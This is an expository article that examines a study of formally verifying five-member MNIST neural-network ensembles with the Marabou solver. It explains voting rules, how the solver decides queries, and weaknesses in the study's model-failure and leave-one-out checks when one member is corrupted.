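# Formal verification of neural-network ensembles with one corrupted member

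## The question, the voting rules and the solver

An ensemble classifier is a group of neural networks, called *members*, that label the same input together. Each member scores every possible class, and a voting rule combines the scores into one prediction. Engineers build ensembles because separately trained networks tend to err on different inputs, so combining their scores often corrects one member's mistake. Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of testing to settle whether a claim about a system is true. For an ensemble, one claim worth settling is that a single bad member cannot change the prediction.

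*Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles* (Kovács, Gunics and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles of five networks that read handwritten digits. Each network receives a grey-scale image as 784 numbers, one per pixel, and returns ten scores, one per digit. An *intact member* was trained as intended and has not been altered since. A *corrupted member* has gone wrong, perhaps because its training data contained no 0s, 1s or 2s, or because somebody tampered with its weights. The full ensemble, F, has five intact members. Replacing one of them with a corrupted member gives the corrupted ensemble, C, and removing the corrupted member leaves the reduced ensemble, R, with four intact members. The paper uses a program called Marabou to check whether F and C predict different digits on any image, and whether C and R do. For each question, Marabou tries either to find such an image or to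 prove that none exists.

The usual way to investigate is to run the ensembles on test images and count how often they disagree. This takes little compute and is informative, but the result covers only the images in the test set. Even if F and C agree on all 10,000 test images of the standard MNIST digit collection, they could still disagree on the next one. Testing every possible image is infeasible because, with 256 grey levels per pixel, the number of possible 784-pixel images has 1,889 digits. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem with networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They judged that even the 1.5 million simulated encounters included in earlier certification work on that system were not enough to prove that the networks had no faulty behaviour.

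A verifier checks an *input region* rather than a list of inputs. The region might contain all images, with every pixel free to take any value from 0 to 1, or only a small neighbourhood of one image, with every pixel within 0.05 of its original value. Either region contains infinitely many points, because the verifier treats pixels as real numbers, and a proof covers all of them. The choice of region greatly affects how useful the proof is. Most points in the region of all images look like static, so an answer about that region may depend on an image that no one would write or scan.

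### Three voting rules

Asking whether the prediction changes requires first specifying how the ensemble makes it. A *logit* is a network's raw score for a class and can be any real number. The softmax function turns a member's logits o₁, …, oₘ for the m classes into probabilities, giving class j the probability exp(oⱼ) / (exp(o₁) + … + exp(oₘ)). These probabilities are positive and add up to 1, and the class with the highest logit also gets the highest probability.

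Under *majority vote*, each member votes for its top class and the class with the most votes wins, even with fewer than half of them. *Probability averaging*, which much of the literature calls soft voting, takes the mean of the members' probabilities for each class and picks the highest mean. The *logit sum* skips softmax: it adds the members' logits class by class and picks the highest total. (Dividing that total by the number of members would change nothing, since it would shrink every class's total by the same factor.)

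These rules agree so often on easy inputs that it is tempting to treat them as interchangeable. They are not. With two classes and three members, a single confident member is enough to separate them:

| | Logits | Probabilities | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10, 0 | 0.99995, 0.00005 | first class |
| Member 2 | 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.88 | second class |
| Member 3 | 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.88 | second class |
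| Total | 10, 4 | 1.24, 1.76 | 1, 2 |
| Winner | first class | second class | second class |

The logit sum picks the first class, and the other two rules pick the second. The first two columns differ because softmax compresses the first member's lead of 10 into a probability just short of 1, and a lead of 1,000 would barely have raised it. Adding logits has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, because a logit equals the logarithm of the probability plus a constant that is the same for all of a member's classes. The products here are about 0.014 for the first class and 0.00004 for the second. A member that gives a class almost no probability therefore comes close to ruling it out under the logit sum, whereas in an average that low probability is just one of several terms.

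Probability averaging and majority vote can also choose different classes. With logits of (3, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.2), majority vote chooses the second class because two members slightly prefer it. Probability averaging chooses the first class because the first member is fairly confident in it, which brings the summed probabilities to about 1.85 for the first class and 1.15 for the second.

The important difference between the voting rules is how far a corrupted member can push the result. The logit sum sets no limit. Multiplying the weights and biases in a network's last layer by 100 makes all its logits 100 times larger without changing its top class. If four intact members each favour the right digit by 200, a corrupted member that favours a wrong one by 1,000 still prevails. A particular network does have a largest logit on a bounded input region, but that limit comes from its weights,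 not from the voting rule. Probability averaging does set a limit. In an ensemble of five, replacing one member changes the mean probability of any class by at most 0.2, and so changes the gap between two classes by at most 0.4. Under majority vote, a corrupted member has one vote, whatever its logits.

A proof for one voting rule does not apply to another, so the statement "this ensemble tolerates one bad member" has a definite meaning only for a specified rule.

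### Queries and verdicts

Each layer of a network like the one in the digit example computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias, to each sum. This step is linear. In the hidden layers, each result then goes through an activation function. Verification work mostly deals with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive, and outputs that input unchanged. It is *inactive* when its input is negative, and outputs 0. The function is linear within each case, so the difficulty of verification comes from not knowing in advance which case applies.

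A *query* is a set of constraints for which the solver seeks a satisfying input. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, describe it as a precondition on the input, which fixes the input region, and a postcondition on the output. *SAT* means that some input in the region satisfies both, and *UNSAT* means that none does. After a SAT verdict, the solver can return the input it found. The solver may also run out of time or memory, which leaves the query undecided.

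*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy network as an example. It has three inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units, v₁ = ReLU(i₁ − i₂) and v₂ = ReLU(2i₂ + i₃). Its output is o = v₂ − v₁. For the input (0, 1, 1), the hidden units are 0 and 3, so the output is 3. If the query is whether the output can be 4 or less, the answer is SAT, with (0, 1, 1) as a witness. If the query is whether the output can be −2 or less, the answer is UNSAT, because v₁ never exceeds 1 and v₂ never drops below 0, so the output never falls below −1.

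To show that a system is safe, people write a query that describes a failure and hope that nothing satisfies it. Here, the query describes an image on which two ensembles predict different digits. SAT means that such an image exists, and the solver returns it as a *counterexample* to the claim that the ensembles always agree. UNSAT proves that they agree throughout the region.

Marabou is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, although the word "SAT" in its verdicts can suggest that it is a SAT solver. A SAT solver handles propositional logic, in which variables are true or false and are joined by "and", "or" and "not". An SMT solver handles logical combinations of statements from a mathematical theory, which for Marabou is linear arithmetic over the real numbers. Katz and colleagues describe the classic design, DPLL(T), in which a propositional engine chooses among the logical cases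 and a separate theory solver checks whether the arithmetic of the chosen cases is consistent. Isac and colleagues implemented this division by coupling the propositional SAT solver CaDiCaL to Marabou, which acts as the theory solver. Both kinds of solver can return the verdict SAT, which means only that a satisfying assignment exists.

Marabou grew out of Reluplex, which extended the simplex method (a standard algorithm for linear constraints) with rules for ReLUs. The first version of Marabou (2019) rebuilt that procedure from scratch with its own linear-programming engine. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor to that version, which accepts more than ten kinds of non-linear constraint and by default runs a newer search instead of the Reluplex procedure.

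### How Marabou decides a query

This example query goes through all the stages but is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units f₁ = ReLU(x) and f₂ = ReLU(−x), and two outputs p = f₁ + f₂ and q = f₁ − f₂. The query asks for an x such that p is at least 0.8 and q is between −0.5 and 0.5. A person can see that no such x exists because p = |x| and q = x, but the solver has to reach that conclusion from the constraints.

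Marabou gives every ReLU two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output. Everything in the query then becomes a linear equation or a bound, except the link between the two variables of each ReLU. Without those links, the simplex method alone could decide the query.

**Bound tightening.** The solver uses the bounds on the input to work out bounds on every later variable. If the sum entering a ReLU can never be negative, the ReLU is always active and its constraint becomes the equation "output equals input". If the sum can never be positive, the output is 0. In the toy network of Isac and colleagues, v₂ is always active because 2i₂ + i₃ cannot be negative. In the present query, x and −x both range from −1 to 1, so both ReLUs are still undecided at this stage. Marabou 2.0 tightens bounds before the search and again whenever the search reaches a new state. The repeated tightening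 is worthwhile because settling a few ReLUs can settle many more. In the collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues, assuming the states of about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to eliminate all the others.

For each undecided ReLU, the solver temporarily replaces the bent line with the triangle that encloses it. If b is the input, with lower bound l and upper bound u, and f is the output, the triangle is defined by f ≥ 0, f ≥ b and f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l). These constraints are linear, so the resulting relaxed problem is easy to solve. Every solution to the true problem also solves the relaxed one, so if the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the true one. If it has a solution, the solver must check whether each f equals ReLU(b). Here, the relaxed problem allows x = 0 with f₁ = f₂ = 0.4, which gives p = 0.8 and q = 0 and so satisfies the query. But ReLU(0) is 0, so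 this solution is spurious.

Marabou 2.0 next runs DeepSoI on the relaxed problem. This procedure, from *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022), is meant to move a spurious solution towards a real one. DeepSoI measures the error of each ReLU as the smaller of f − b and f, which is 0.4 for both units in the example, and adds up the errors. It then tries patterns of active and inactive units, chosen partly at random, and minimises the resulting linear cost for each pattern. If the total error reaches zero, every ReLU constraint holds, so the assignment is genuine and the verdict is SAT. In the example no pattern reaches zero, so the solver has to branch.

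In a case split, the solver picks an undecided ReLU, giving priority to those with a large estimated effect on the total error, and divides the query into two branches. The ReLU is active in one branch and inactive in the other. Each branch is a new query that goes through the same stages.

- If f₁ is active, x is at least 0 and f₁ = x. Bound tightening now settles the second unit as well, since −x cannot be positive, and f₂ = 0. Both p and q equal x, so p − q = 0. But the query requires p ≥ 0.8 and q ≤ 0.5, and hence p − q ≥ 0.3.
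- If f₁ is inactive, x is at most 0, f₁ = 0 and f₂ = −x. Now p + q = 0, while the query requires p ≥ 0.8 and q ≥ −0.5, and hence p + q ≥ 0.3.

Each branch ends in a contradiction and closes. Every input to the network falls into one branch or the other, so the whole query is UNSAT. A larger network may need splits within splits. These form a tree, and every leaf must close before the solver can return UNSAT.

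A SAT verdict needs only one open leaf with a consistent assignment. If the requirement on p is relaxed from 0.8 to 0.4, x = 0.45 satisfies every constraint, and the solver stops without exploring the remaining branches. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that anyone can check a SAT verdict by running the returned input through the network, whereas an UNSAT verdict depends on the entire tree. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the number of splits in the tree could be exponential in the number of neurons.

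The procedure is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that with exact arithmetic and unlimited time it always reaches the right verdict. But most verifiers calculate with rounded floating-point numbers, and Isac and colleagues report that even the best of them occasionally return wrong results. Marabou 2.0 can therefore write a certificate for an UNSAT verdict, which records the tree and, for each leaf, a way to combine the linear constraints into an evident contradiction, as the subtraction that produced "0 ≥ 0.3" did above. A separate, simpler program can check the certificate. In the tests of PICID, which builds on Marabou, more than 99% of the proofs passed an independent check, and the proof mechanism identified the suspect steps in the one query that PICID got wrong. An UNSAT verdict without a certificate is still much stronger evidence than any test run, but relying on it means assuming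 that rounding errors did not change the result.

### Several networks on one input

So far the query has concerned one network. Comparing two ensembles means reasoning about several networks at once. The procedure needs no change for this, because it operates on constraints regardless of how many networks they came from, but the user needs to assemble the constraints carefully.

Kovács and colleagues describe the encoding for Marabou, which numbers its variables from 0. All the networks must use the same input variables, and every other variable needs its own number. For digit networks with 64 ReLUs in one hidden layer, the 784 pixels could be numbered 0 to 783. The first network needs 64 variables for the sums entering its ReLUs, 64 for the values leaving them and 10 for its logits, which could be numbered 784 to 921. The second network's variables would be numbered 922 to 1,059, and so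 on. An intact member that belongs to both ensembles needs encoding only once, because its logits can be added to both totals.

The networks must share the same input variables, but each needs its own hidden variables. If two networks had separate input variables, the solver could give one network an image of a 3 and the other an image of a 7, and we could conclude nothing about the ensembles from a SAT verdict. If two networks shared a hidden variable, each would constrain the other's calculations, and the solver might return UNSAT for a query that has solutions.

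Amir and colleagues describe the same construction as one large composite network and show two ways to finish it. To verify an ensemble as a whole, they turn the members' output layers into an internal layer and add a new output layer that averages them. To find inputs on which two members both err, they omit the averaging layer and place the two lists of outputs side by side, so that the postcondition can refer to both. Marabou users have also joined several copies of a single robot controller, using the state after each step as the input to the next, to search for infinite loops in the robot's behaviour. There, Marabou inferred the structure of the joined network from the constraints alone and could tighten bounds across all of it.

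The query must also encode the voting rule as constraints, and the three rules differ greatly in how hard they are to encode. The logit sum is easy because a linear equation over the members' logits gives each class's total, so the rule adds no case splits of its own. Stating that two ensembles predict *different* classes does require a disjunction, an "or" over possible pairs of classes, which Marabou also supports. Majority vote consists of comparisons and counting, which disjunctions can in principle express, but Kovács and colleagues regard the number of possible vote distributions as a serious obstacle.

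Probability averaging needs softmax, which is built from exponentials. Kovács and colleagues write that Marabou does not support softmax layers and that users must remove them in advance. That is slightly too strong for the version they used. Wu and colleagues' table of supported constraints for Marabou 2.0 lists softmax as supported in the preprocessor, in the bound-tightening analyses and, only as a relaxation, in the interface to outside optimisation software. Softmax is not supported in the complete search procedure, in the separate refinement mode that handles some other smooth functions, or in proof production. The reason is that one split makes a ReLU exact, because it consists of two straight pieces, but no finite number of splits makes an exponential curve exact. A relaxation of softmax could still prove UNSAT when even the relaxed problem has no solution, but the solver would have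 no complete method for deciding cases where a spurious solution turns up.

Kovács and colleagues were right to remove softmax for a full decision. Removing it doesn't change a single classifier's top class, because softmax preserves the order of the logits. In an ensemble, however, it replaces probability averaging with the logit sum, the only one of the three voting rules that doesn't limit a corrupted member's influence.

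## The model-failure check: replacing one member of five

The model-failure check tests whether F and C can predict different classes for the same input. Kovács and colleagues ran it on test images and with Marabou. On the test images, corrupting a member made little difference. In most of the cases it decided, Marabou found an input that F and C classify differently. Both findings can be true, but they are hard to compare because Marabou used a different voting rule, and Kovács and colleagues do not specify the input region it used.

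### The networks, the fault and the test results

The study uses five network designs, all trained on MNIST. The simplest has no hidden layer, so each of its ten logits is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels plus a bias. Two designs have one hidden layer, with 32 or 64 ReLUs. The other two are convolutional. They slide three-by-three-pixel filters across the image and compute the logits from the filters' responses. Each design has 17 intact networks, trained from different random starting weights.

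They also trained 28 corrupted networks per design, each with three digits missing from its training data. They trained seven without 0, 1 and 2, seven without 1, 2 and 3, seven without 2, 3 and 4, and seven without 3, 4 and 5. Each network still has ten outputs and can recognize the other digits, so the fault is mild, as they acknowledge. The study doesn't cover networks with scrambled weights or networks that an attacker has altered to misread a chosen image, either of which could behave much worse.

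For each design, the tests used 100 random ensembles of five drawn from the 17 intact networks. These ensembles are far from independent, since each intact network appears in about 29 of them. A corrupted network of the same design then replaced the first member, once for each set of missing digits, and F and C were run on the same MNIST images using probability averaging. The ranges below cover the four sets of missing digits. The gap is the mean probability of the top digit minus that of the runner-up.

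| Design | Accuracy of F | Accuracy of C | Predictions changed | Fall in average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 92.57% | 92.41–92.46% | 0.96–1.21% | 0.079–0.099 |
| 32 hidden ReLUs | 96.50% | 96.42–96.65% | 0.55–0.65% | 0.096–0.109 |
| 64 hidden ReLUs | 97.43% | 97.35–97.49% | 0.31–0.42% | 0.101–0.112 |
| Convolutional, 16 filters | 98.23% | 98.23–98.35% | 0.30–0.33% | 0.102–0.114 |
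| Convolutional, 32 filters | 98.15% | 98.16–98.22% | 0.26–0.31% | 0.106–0.116 |

Accuracy never fell by more than 0.16 percentage points. In 11 of the 20 combinations of design and missing digits, C was slightly more accurate than F, and the largest gain (0.15 points) was almost as big as the largest loss. Kovács and colleagues attribute such gains to chance, which is reasonable, and to the mildness of the fault. They also call the gains rare, but gains occurred in more than half of the combinations. Only the networks without a hidden layer lost accuracy for every set of missing digits.

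Accuracy also doesn't reflect most of the changes in prediction. When the corrupted member of a linear ensemble was trained without any 2s, 3s or 4s, the prediction changed on 1.21% of the images, or about 121 in 10,000, but accuracy fell by only 0.12 points, or 12 images. Most of the changes must therefore have either replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out, with one error corrected for each new one.

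The gap narrows about as much as one would expect from the fault. About 30% of test images show a digit that the corrupted member was not trained on. If it confidently predicts a wrong digit for each of them, the right digit's mean probability falls by 0.2 and the wrong digit's rises by 0.2, so the gap narrows by 0.4. Averaged over all test images, the gap narrows by about 0.12.

This arithmetic also explains why so few predictions changed. Under probability averaging, replacing one member of five can narrow the gap by at most 0.4, so no replacement can change the prediction on an image where F's gap is larger than that. F's average gap was 0.84 for the linear networks and 0.98 for the convolutional networks with 32 filters. Since a gap cannot exceed 1, at least 74% and 96% of the images, respectively, must have a gap above 0.4, and even a more severe fault could not have changed the predictions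 on those images.

### The query

There are 50 solver instances for each combination of design and set of missing digits. Each instance contains six networks, five intact and one corrupted, because F and C share four members. All six take the same 784 pixel variables as input.

Let aⱼ be the logit that the replaced member gives digit j, cⱼ the corrupted member's logit for that digit, and rⱼ the sum of the other four members' logits. The totals for digit j are then

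sⱼ = aⱼ + rⱼ in F, and s′ⱼ = cⱼ + rⱼ in C.

For the linear networks this makes 784 pixels, 60 logits and 20 totals, which matches the 864 variables that the authors report.

The query also has to state that F and C predict different digits. It does so with a disjunction, which holds if at least one pair of different digits i and j meets both of these conditions:

- sᵢ ≥ sₖ for every digit k
- s′ᵢ ≤ s′ⱼ − 0.001

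The first condition makes i a top digit in F. The second puts j ahead of i in C, so C cannot predict i. C need not predict j, because a third digit may be ahead of both. The second condition would ideally be s′ᵢ < s′ⱼ, but Marabou accepts only non-strict inequalities, so j must lead by at least 0.001.

With ten digits there are 90 ordered pairs, and Marabou must rule out all of them before it can return UNSAT. The formula in the paper lets i, j and k run up to the number of members (five) instead of the number of digits (ten), which is probably a misprint. Taken literally, the formula would ignore the digits 5 to 9, and the solver would often return inputs on which both ensembles predict, say, a 7.

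Wu and colleagues list disjunctions among the constraints that Marabou's complete search can decide exactly, by splitting them into cases as it does for ReLUs. The linear networks need no other splits, because the totals of F and C are both linear in the pixels. If the input region only bounds the pixels, the check reduces to at most 90 problems with only linear constraints. Any standard optimisation package could solve these, providing an independent check on Marabou's results.

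Subtracting one total from the other removes the four shared members:

s′ⱼ − sⱼ = cⱼ − aⱼ

The same subtraction for a pair of digits gives C's lead for i over j:

s′ᵢ − s′ⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ) − [(aᵢ − aⱼ) − (cᵢ − cⱼ)]

The term in square brackets is how much less the corrupted member favours i over j than the replaced member did. If that amount exceeds F's lead for i over j, j overtakes i. The other four members affect the outcome only through their contribution to F's lead.

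This derivation does not depend on the replacement being faulty. Replacing the first member with one of the 12 intact networks left over from the pool of 17 would also change that member's logits, and could change the prediction wherever F's lead was small enough. The study does not include this comparison, so it is hard to tell how many of its SAT verdicts result from the missing digits and how many from ordinary variation between separately trained networks. I suspect ordinary variation alone would produce many of them over a large input region.

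### A three-member example

A smaller ensemble shows how the check works. It has three members, two classes, A and B, and one input x between 0 and 1. Only differences between logits matter, so one number is enough to describe each member: its logit for A minus its logit for B. The three intact members have

d₁ = 1 − 2x, d₂ = 1 − 2x and d₃ = 1 − x.

F's total is 3 − 5x, so F predicts A until x reaches 0.6 and B after that. Now a corrupted member with the value −ReLU(4x − 1) takes the place of the first member. It is neutral up to x = 0.25 and then favours B more and more strongly. C's total is

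2 − 3x − ReLU(4x − 1),

which equals 2 − 3x up to x = 0.25 and 3 − 7x from there on. It reaches zero at x = 3/7, or about 0.4286. F and C therefore disagree between 3/7 and 0.6, and a query over the whole range from 0 to 1 is SAT. One counterexample is x = 0.5, where F's total is 0.5 and C's is −0.5. The formula above gives the same result: the replaced member was neutral at this point and the corrupted member favours B by 1, which is more than F's lead of 0.5.

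If the input region is limited to the range from 0 to 0.4, the solver returns UNSAT. F's total is at least 1 throughout this region, so B cannot be F's top class. The remaining possibility is that A is F's top class while B leads in C by at least 0.001, which the solver can check in two branches.

- If the ReLU is inactive, x is at most 0.25, and C's total is 2 − 3x, which is at least 1.25.
- If the ReLU is active, x is between 0.25 and 0.4, and C's total is 3 − 7x, which is at least 0.2.

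A leads in both branches, so both close. (Marabou would not even need to split here. Over this region, 2 − 3x is at least 0.8 and the ReLU's output is at most 0.6, so bound tightening alone keeps C's total at 0.2 or above.)

### The verdicts

Marabou had 1,200 seconds for each instance. It ran out of memory on every convolutional ensemble, so there are verdicts only for the other three designs, which account for 600 model-failure queries. Kovács and colleagues report that most instances were SAT and some were UNSAT. They show the breakdown by design and missing digits only in bar charts, without stating the counts. They also found a few false SATs, in which the two ensembles predicted the same digit on the input Marabou returned.

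A high share of SAT verdicts is compatible with test results that showed few problems, because a single input anywhere in the region that satisfies the query is enough for SAT.

The paper concludes that in many cases the ensemble's prediction remains unchanged under any single-model failure. This is broader than what its queries test, since each query replaces one particular member with one particular corrupted network. An UNSAT result means that this replacement is harmless within the region, but another faulty network in the same place might not be.

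### False SATs, ties and the tolerance

Kovács and colleagues blame the false SATs on how they encoded the comparison, and say that the predicted values differed by less than the tolerance of 0.001. This cannot explain false SATs under the condition on C, which requires j to lead i by *at least* 0.001. A smaller difference fails that condition, so the tolerance makes the query harder to satisfy and can hide a real disagreement.

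A better candidate is the condition on F, which has no tolerance. It requires only that no other digit has a higher total than i, so when two digits tie for the top, the solver may treat either as F's prediction. In the three-member example, suppose the input region runs from 0.6 to 1. C predicts B throughout. F also predicts B, except at x = 0.6, where its total is exactly zero. The query is SAT because A counts as a top class in F at that point. If the software that runs the ensemble resolves ties in favour of B, both ensembles predict B everywhere and the verdict is a false SAT.

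A solver can easily return an exact tie, because the simplex method tends to return points where some of the constraints are only just met. Rounding makes this worse. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, point out that even 0.1 has no exact representation in binary. If j is ahead of i in F by a millionth, the solver may still accept i as the top digit, while the ensemble predicts j. C also predicts j, so the two agree and the "counterexample" is not a real one.

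This would fit the reported observation if the values that differed by less than 0.001 were F's two highest totals. Anyone with the logs could check this by computing F's lead on each false counterexample. The remedy would be to require a lead in F as well, with sᵢ ≥ sₖ + 0.001 for every other digit k. An UNSAT result would then no longer cover inputs on which F's lead is smaller than 0.001.

There is a further problem with calling these cases misreported UNSAT instances, because even if F and C agree on the returned input, another input in the region might be a counterexample. The authors could have checked by excluding the tie and running the query again. UNSAT is certain in advance only in their equivalence task, which compares an ensemble with itself, and they do not say which task produced the false SATs. If the equivalence task did, ties cannot be the cause, because without a numerical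 error one digit cannot be level with or ahead of another and also 0.001 behind it in the same totals.

Because of the tolerance, an UNSAT verdict proves only that no digit leads F's top digit in C by 0.001 or more. F's top digit may still lose in C by less than that. In the three-member example, the query over inputs from 0 to 0.4286 is UNSAT because B's lead in C never reaches 0.001. But at 0.4286, F predicts A while C's total is −0.0002, so C predicts B. Disagreements this small hardly matter in practice, but they make the paper's claim that UNSAT means the two ensembles always agree slightly too strong.

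Setting the tolerance to zero would not help much. UNSAT would then prove complete agreement, but the query would be SAT whenever F had a tie anywhere in the region, even if C was an exact copy of F.

### The missing input region

Kovács and colleagues do not state which input region their queries cover. They describe the ensembles with UNSAT verdicts as "absolutely robust" and write that no adversarial inputs exist for them, which suggests the region contained all images. I find this hard to believe.

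Suppose that it did contain all images. F reads most digits correctly, so it predicts 3 for some images and 7 for others. Now fade one of the 3s gradually into one of the 7s. Every image along the way is in the region, and F's totals change without jumps, so at some point F's prediction switches and two digits, i and j, are tied for the top. The query lets either of them count as F's prediction. For the verdict to be UNSAT, i and j must therefore be within 0.001 of each other in C too. According to the formula for C's lead, this means that the corrupted member favours i over j by almost exactly the same amount as the replaced member did:

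|(cᵢ − cⱼ) − (aᵢ − aⱼ)| < 0.001

The same must hold at every tie for the top on every such path between two images. The two networks started from different random weights, and one was trained without three of the digits, so they are extremely unlikely to match this closely across a huge set of blurred, in-between images.

The test results also count against it. F and C disagreed on between 0.26% and 1.21% of the test images on average. If the region contains all images, each of these is already a counterexample, found without a solver. These figures are for probability averaging, so one would have to repeat the count with summed logits. A single test image would refute an UNSAT verdict over all images if C's total for F's top digit were at least 0.001 below its total for another digit. Checking the test set for such an image takes very little time.

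UNSAT verdicts are much more plausible for a small region. Close to a clear image, F may predict the same digit throughout, with a lead large enough that replacing one member can't change the prediction, as happens from 0 to 0.4 in the three-member example. A SAT verdict would also be more informative there, since it would reveal a weakness worth knowing about, whereas SAT is almost certain over all images. Until the region is known, the share of SAT verdicts is weak evidence of how robust these ensembles are.

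Some of the UNSAT verdicts may also be wrong. Wu and colleagues list ReLUs and disjunctions among the constraints for which Marabou can produce certificates, but the ensemble study does not mention any certificates.

The published size of the queries does not reveal the region, because Marabou stores bounds on variables separately from equations. The linear networks' queries have 80 equations, 60 for the logits and 20 for the totals. The scripts, which are in the public archive Zenodo, should be more informative, because any bounds they place on the 784 pixel variables would show which images the verdicts cover.

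### Averaging in the tests, summing in the solver

Even with a known region, the verdicts would not show whether the tested ensembles are robust, because the tests averaged the members' probabilities, while the version given to the solver removed softmax and added the logits. The paper states that its workflow ensures consistency between the experiments and the verification, which is true of the individual networks but not of the ensembles.

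The rule was changed because Marabou's complete search cannot handle softmax, but the change also matters a great deal for this fault. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which pushes the correct digit's logit up and every other digit's logit down for each training image. A digit missing from the training data is never the correct one, so its logit is only ever pushed down. The push weakens as the digit's probability approaches zero, and the paper does not report how low the logits ended up. Still, a network that never saw a 0 in training may well give that digit a very low score, even on a clear picture of a 0.

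Suppose that 0 and 6 are the only plausible classes for such a picture. Each of the four intact members gives 0 a logit 3 higher than 6, and the corrupted member gives 6 a logit 15 higher than 0. Under the logit sum, 6 wins by 3. Under probability averaging, each intact member gives 0 a probability of about 0.95 and the corrupted member gives it almost zero, so 0 wins with a mean of 0.76 against 0.24. A SAT verdict for the logit sum may therefore reflect a weakness that the tested ensemble does not have.

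This also happens in the three-member example. At x = 0.43, F predicts A under all three voting rules. C's logits sum to −0.01, so it predicts B under the logit-sum rule. It still predicts A under probability averaging, by a narrow margin, and under majority vote, by two votes to one.

An UNSAT verdict for summed logits does not carry over to probability averaging either. Suppose three members favour A by 2, A by 10 and B by 2 in logits, and we replace the first with one that favours B by 2. A's summed lead falls from 10 to 6, so the prediction from summed logits stays the same. But A's mean probability falls from 0.67 to 0.41, so probability averaging switches to B.

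Softmax can be kept if an incomplete method is acceptable. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) encloses softmax between simpler functions that an optimiser can handle. Limits on the differences between logits imply limits on the probabilities. With two classes, for example, a logit lead between 2 and 3 gives the leading class a probability between 0.88 and 0.95. The paper derives tighter bounds than this and applies them to an ensemble of five MNIST networks with averaged probabilities. For each of the first 100 test images, it lets every pixel vary by two, three or four grey levels and calculates how bad the ensemble's score could get.

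One of their scores is the negative logarithm of the probability the ensemble assigns to the right digit. It averaged 0.105 on the unaltered images. With their tightest bounds, the worst case averaged at most 0.251 for changes of two grey levels, 0.420 for three and 0.690 for four, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.78, 0.66 and 0.50. The calculation took about 92 seconds per image.

Wei and colleagues' bounds could support a model-failure check for probability averaging, although they did not study replacing a member. Replacing one member of five lowers the right digit's mean probability by at most 0.2. If a bound shows that this probability stays above 0.7 in F throughout a neighbourhood, it must stay above 0.5 in C. A digit with more than half of the probability is always the one predicted, so F and C would agree on every input in the neighbourhood, whatever network replaced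 the member. The averages suggest that a typical image would pass this check at two grey levels and fail it at three. A failure would not settle whether F and C agree, because the true minimum may be higher than the bound.

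## The leave-one-out check: removing the corrupted member

The leave-one-out check tests whether C, which contains the corrupted member, and R, which doesn't, can predict different classes for the same input. In their solver runs, Kovács and colleagues remove only the corrupted member, although their list of metrics uses the term more broadly, for removing each model in turn. They never compare F with R, the comparison that "leave-one-out" usually suggests, in which a member is removed from a healthy ensemble.

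Comparing C with R suits an operator who suspects one member of a working ensemble. The operator already has C and can build R by leaving the suspect out. F may be unavailable, because it needs the suspect as it was before the fault. (With a clean backup, the operator could simply restore it.)

### The query

As before, cⱼ is the corrupted member's logit for digit j and rⱼ is the sum of the four intact members' logits. C's total for digit j is cⱼ + rⱼ and R's total is rⱼ. With C first, the query holds if at least one pair of different digits i and j meets both of these conditions:

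- cᵢ + rᵢ ≥ cₖ + rₖ for every digit k
- rᵢ ≤ rⱼ − 0.001

The first makes i a top digit in C, and the second puts j ahead of i in R. The check doesn't use the logits of the member that the corrupted one replaced, so the operator doesn't need them.

C adds up five logits per digit and R adds up four, but the query doesn't need to divide these totals into averages because each condition compares totals within a single ensemble. Division would matter when checking whether two ensembles return nearly the same numbers, since five logits can add up to more than four even when the ensembles agree on every digit. Here it affects only the tolerance, because a lead of 0.001 in R's totals is a lead of 0.00025 in its averages.

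Subtracting the totals shows what the solver is looking for:

rᵢ − rⱼ = (C's lead for i over j) − (cᵢ − cⱼ)

If C predicts class i, removing the corrupted member makes class j overtake i exactly when that member's margin for i over j exceeds C's total margin for i over j.

### What the verdict tells an operator

UNSAT means that removing the suspect changes no prediction in the input region. The operator can remove it at once or wait until a replacement is ready without affecting those predictions. The suspect may still be corrupted, since it could be wrong on many inputs without ever outweighing the other four members.

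A SAT result includes an input on which removing the suspect changes the prediction. It doesn't prove which of the two predictions is right, or even that the suspect is faulty. Removing a healthy member should also change the prediction on some inputs, or there would be little point in having it. Running the same query on F and R would show how often removing a healthy member gives SAT. The study lacks this baseline here too.

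Both verdicts hold for the logit sum. Under probability averaging, the operator often doesn't need a solver. The gap between two classes in C is one fifth of the corrupted member's gap plus four fifths of R's. The corrupted member's gap cannot exceed 1, so it contributes at most 0.2. Wherever C's top class leads by more than 0.2, R must have the same top class, so removing the suspect cannot change the prediction. The same is true of removing any other single member.

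### Three ensembles, three comparisons

In the three-member example, removing the corrupted member leaves the second and third members, with values 1 − 2x and 1 − x. R's total is 2 − 3x, so R predicts A until x reaches 2/3 and B after that. F changes class at 0.6 and C at 3/7, which divides the inputs into four ranges:

| Input x | F | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3/7 | A | A | A |
| 3/7 to 0.6 | A | B | A |
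| 0.6 to 2/3 | B | B | A |
| 2/3 to 1 | B | B | B |

C and R disagree between 3/7 and 2/3, so the leave-one-out check over the whole range is SAT. Within that interval, removing the corrupted member can restore F's prediction or change it. At x = 0.5, removal restores F's prediction, A. At x = 0.63, F and C both predict B, and removal changes the prediction to A. The intact first member also favoured B at that point, so R lacks a vote that F needed. A solver could return either input as its counterexample.

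At x = 0.43, where C's prediction depends on the voting rule, R predicts A under both the logit sum and probability averaging. Removing the corrupted member therefore changes the prediction only under the logit sum.

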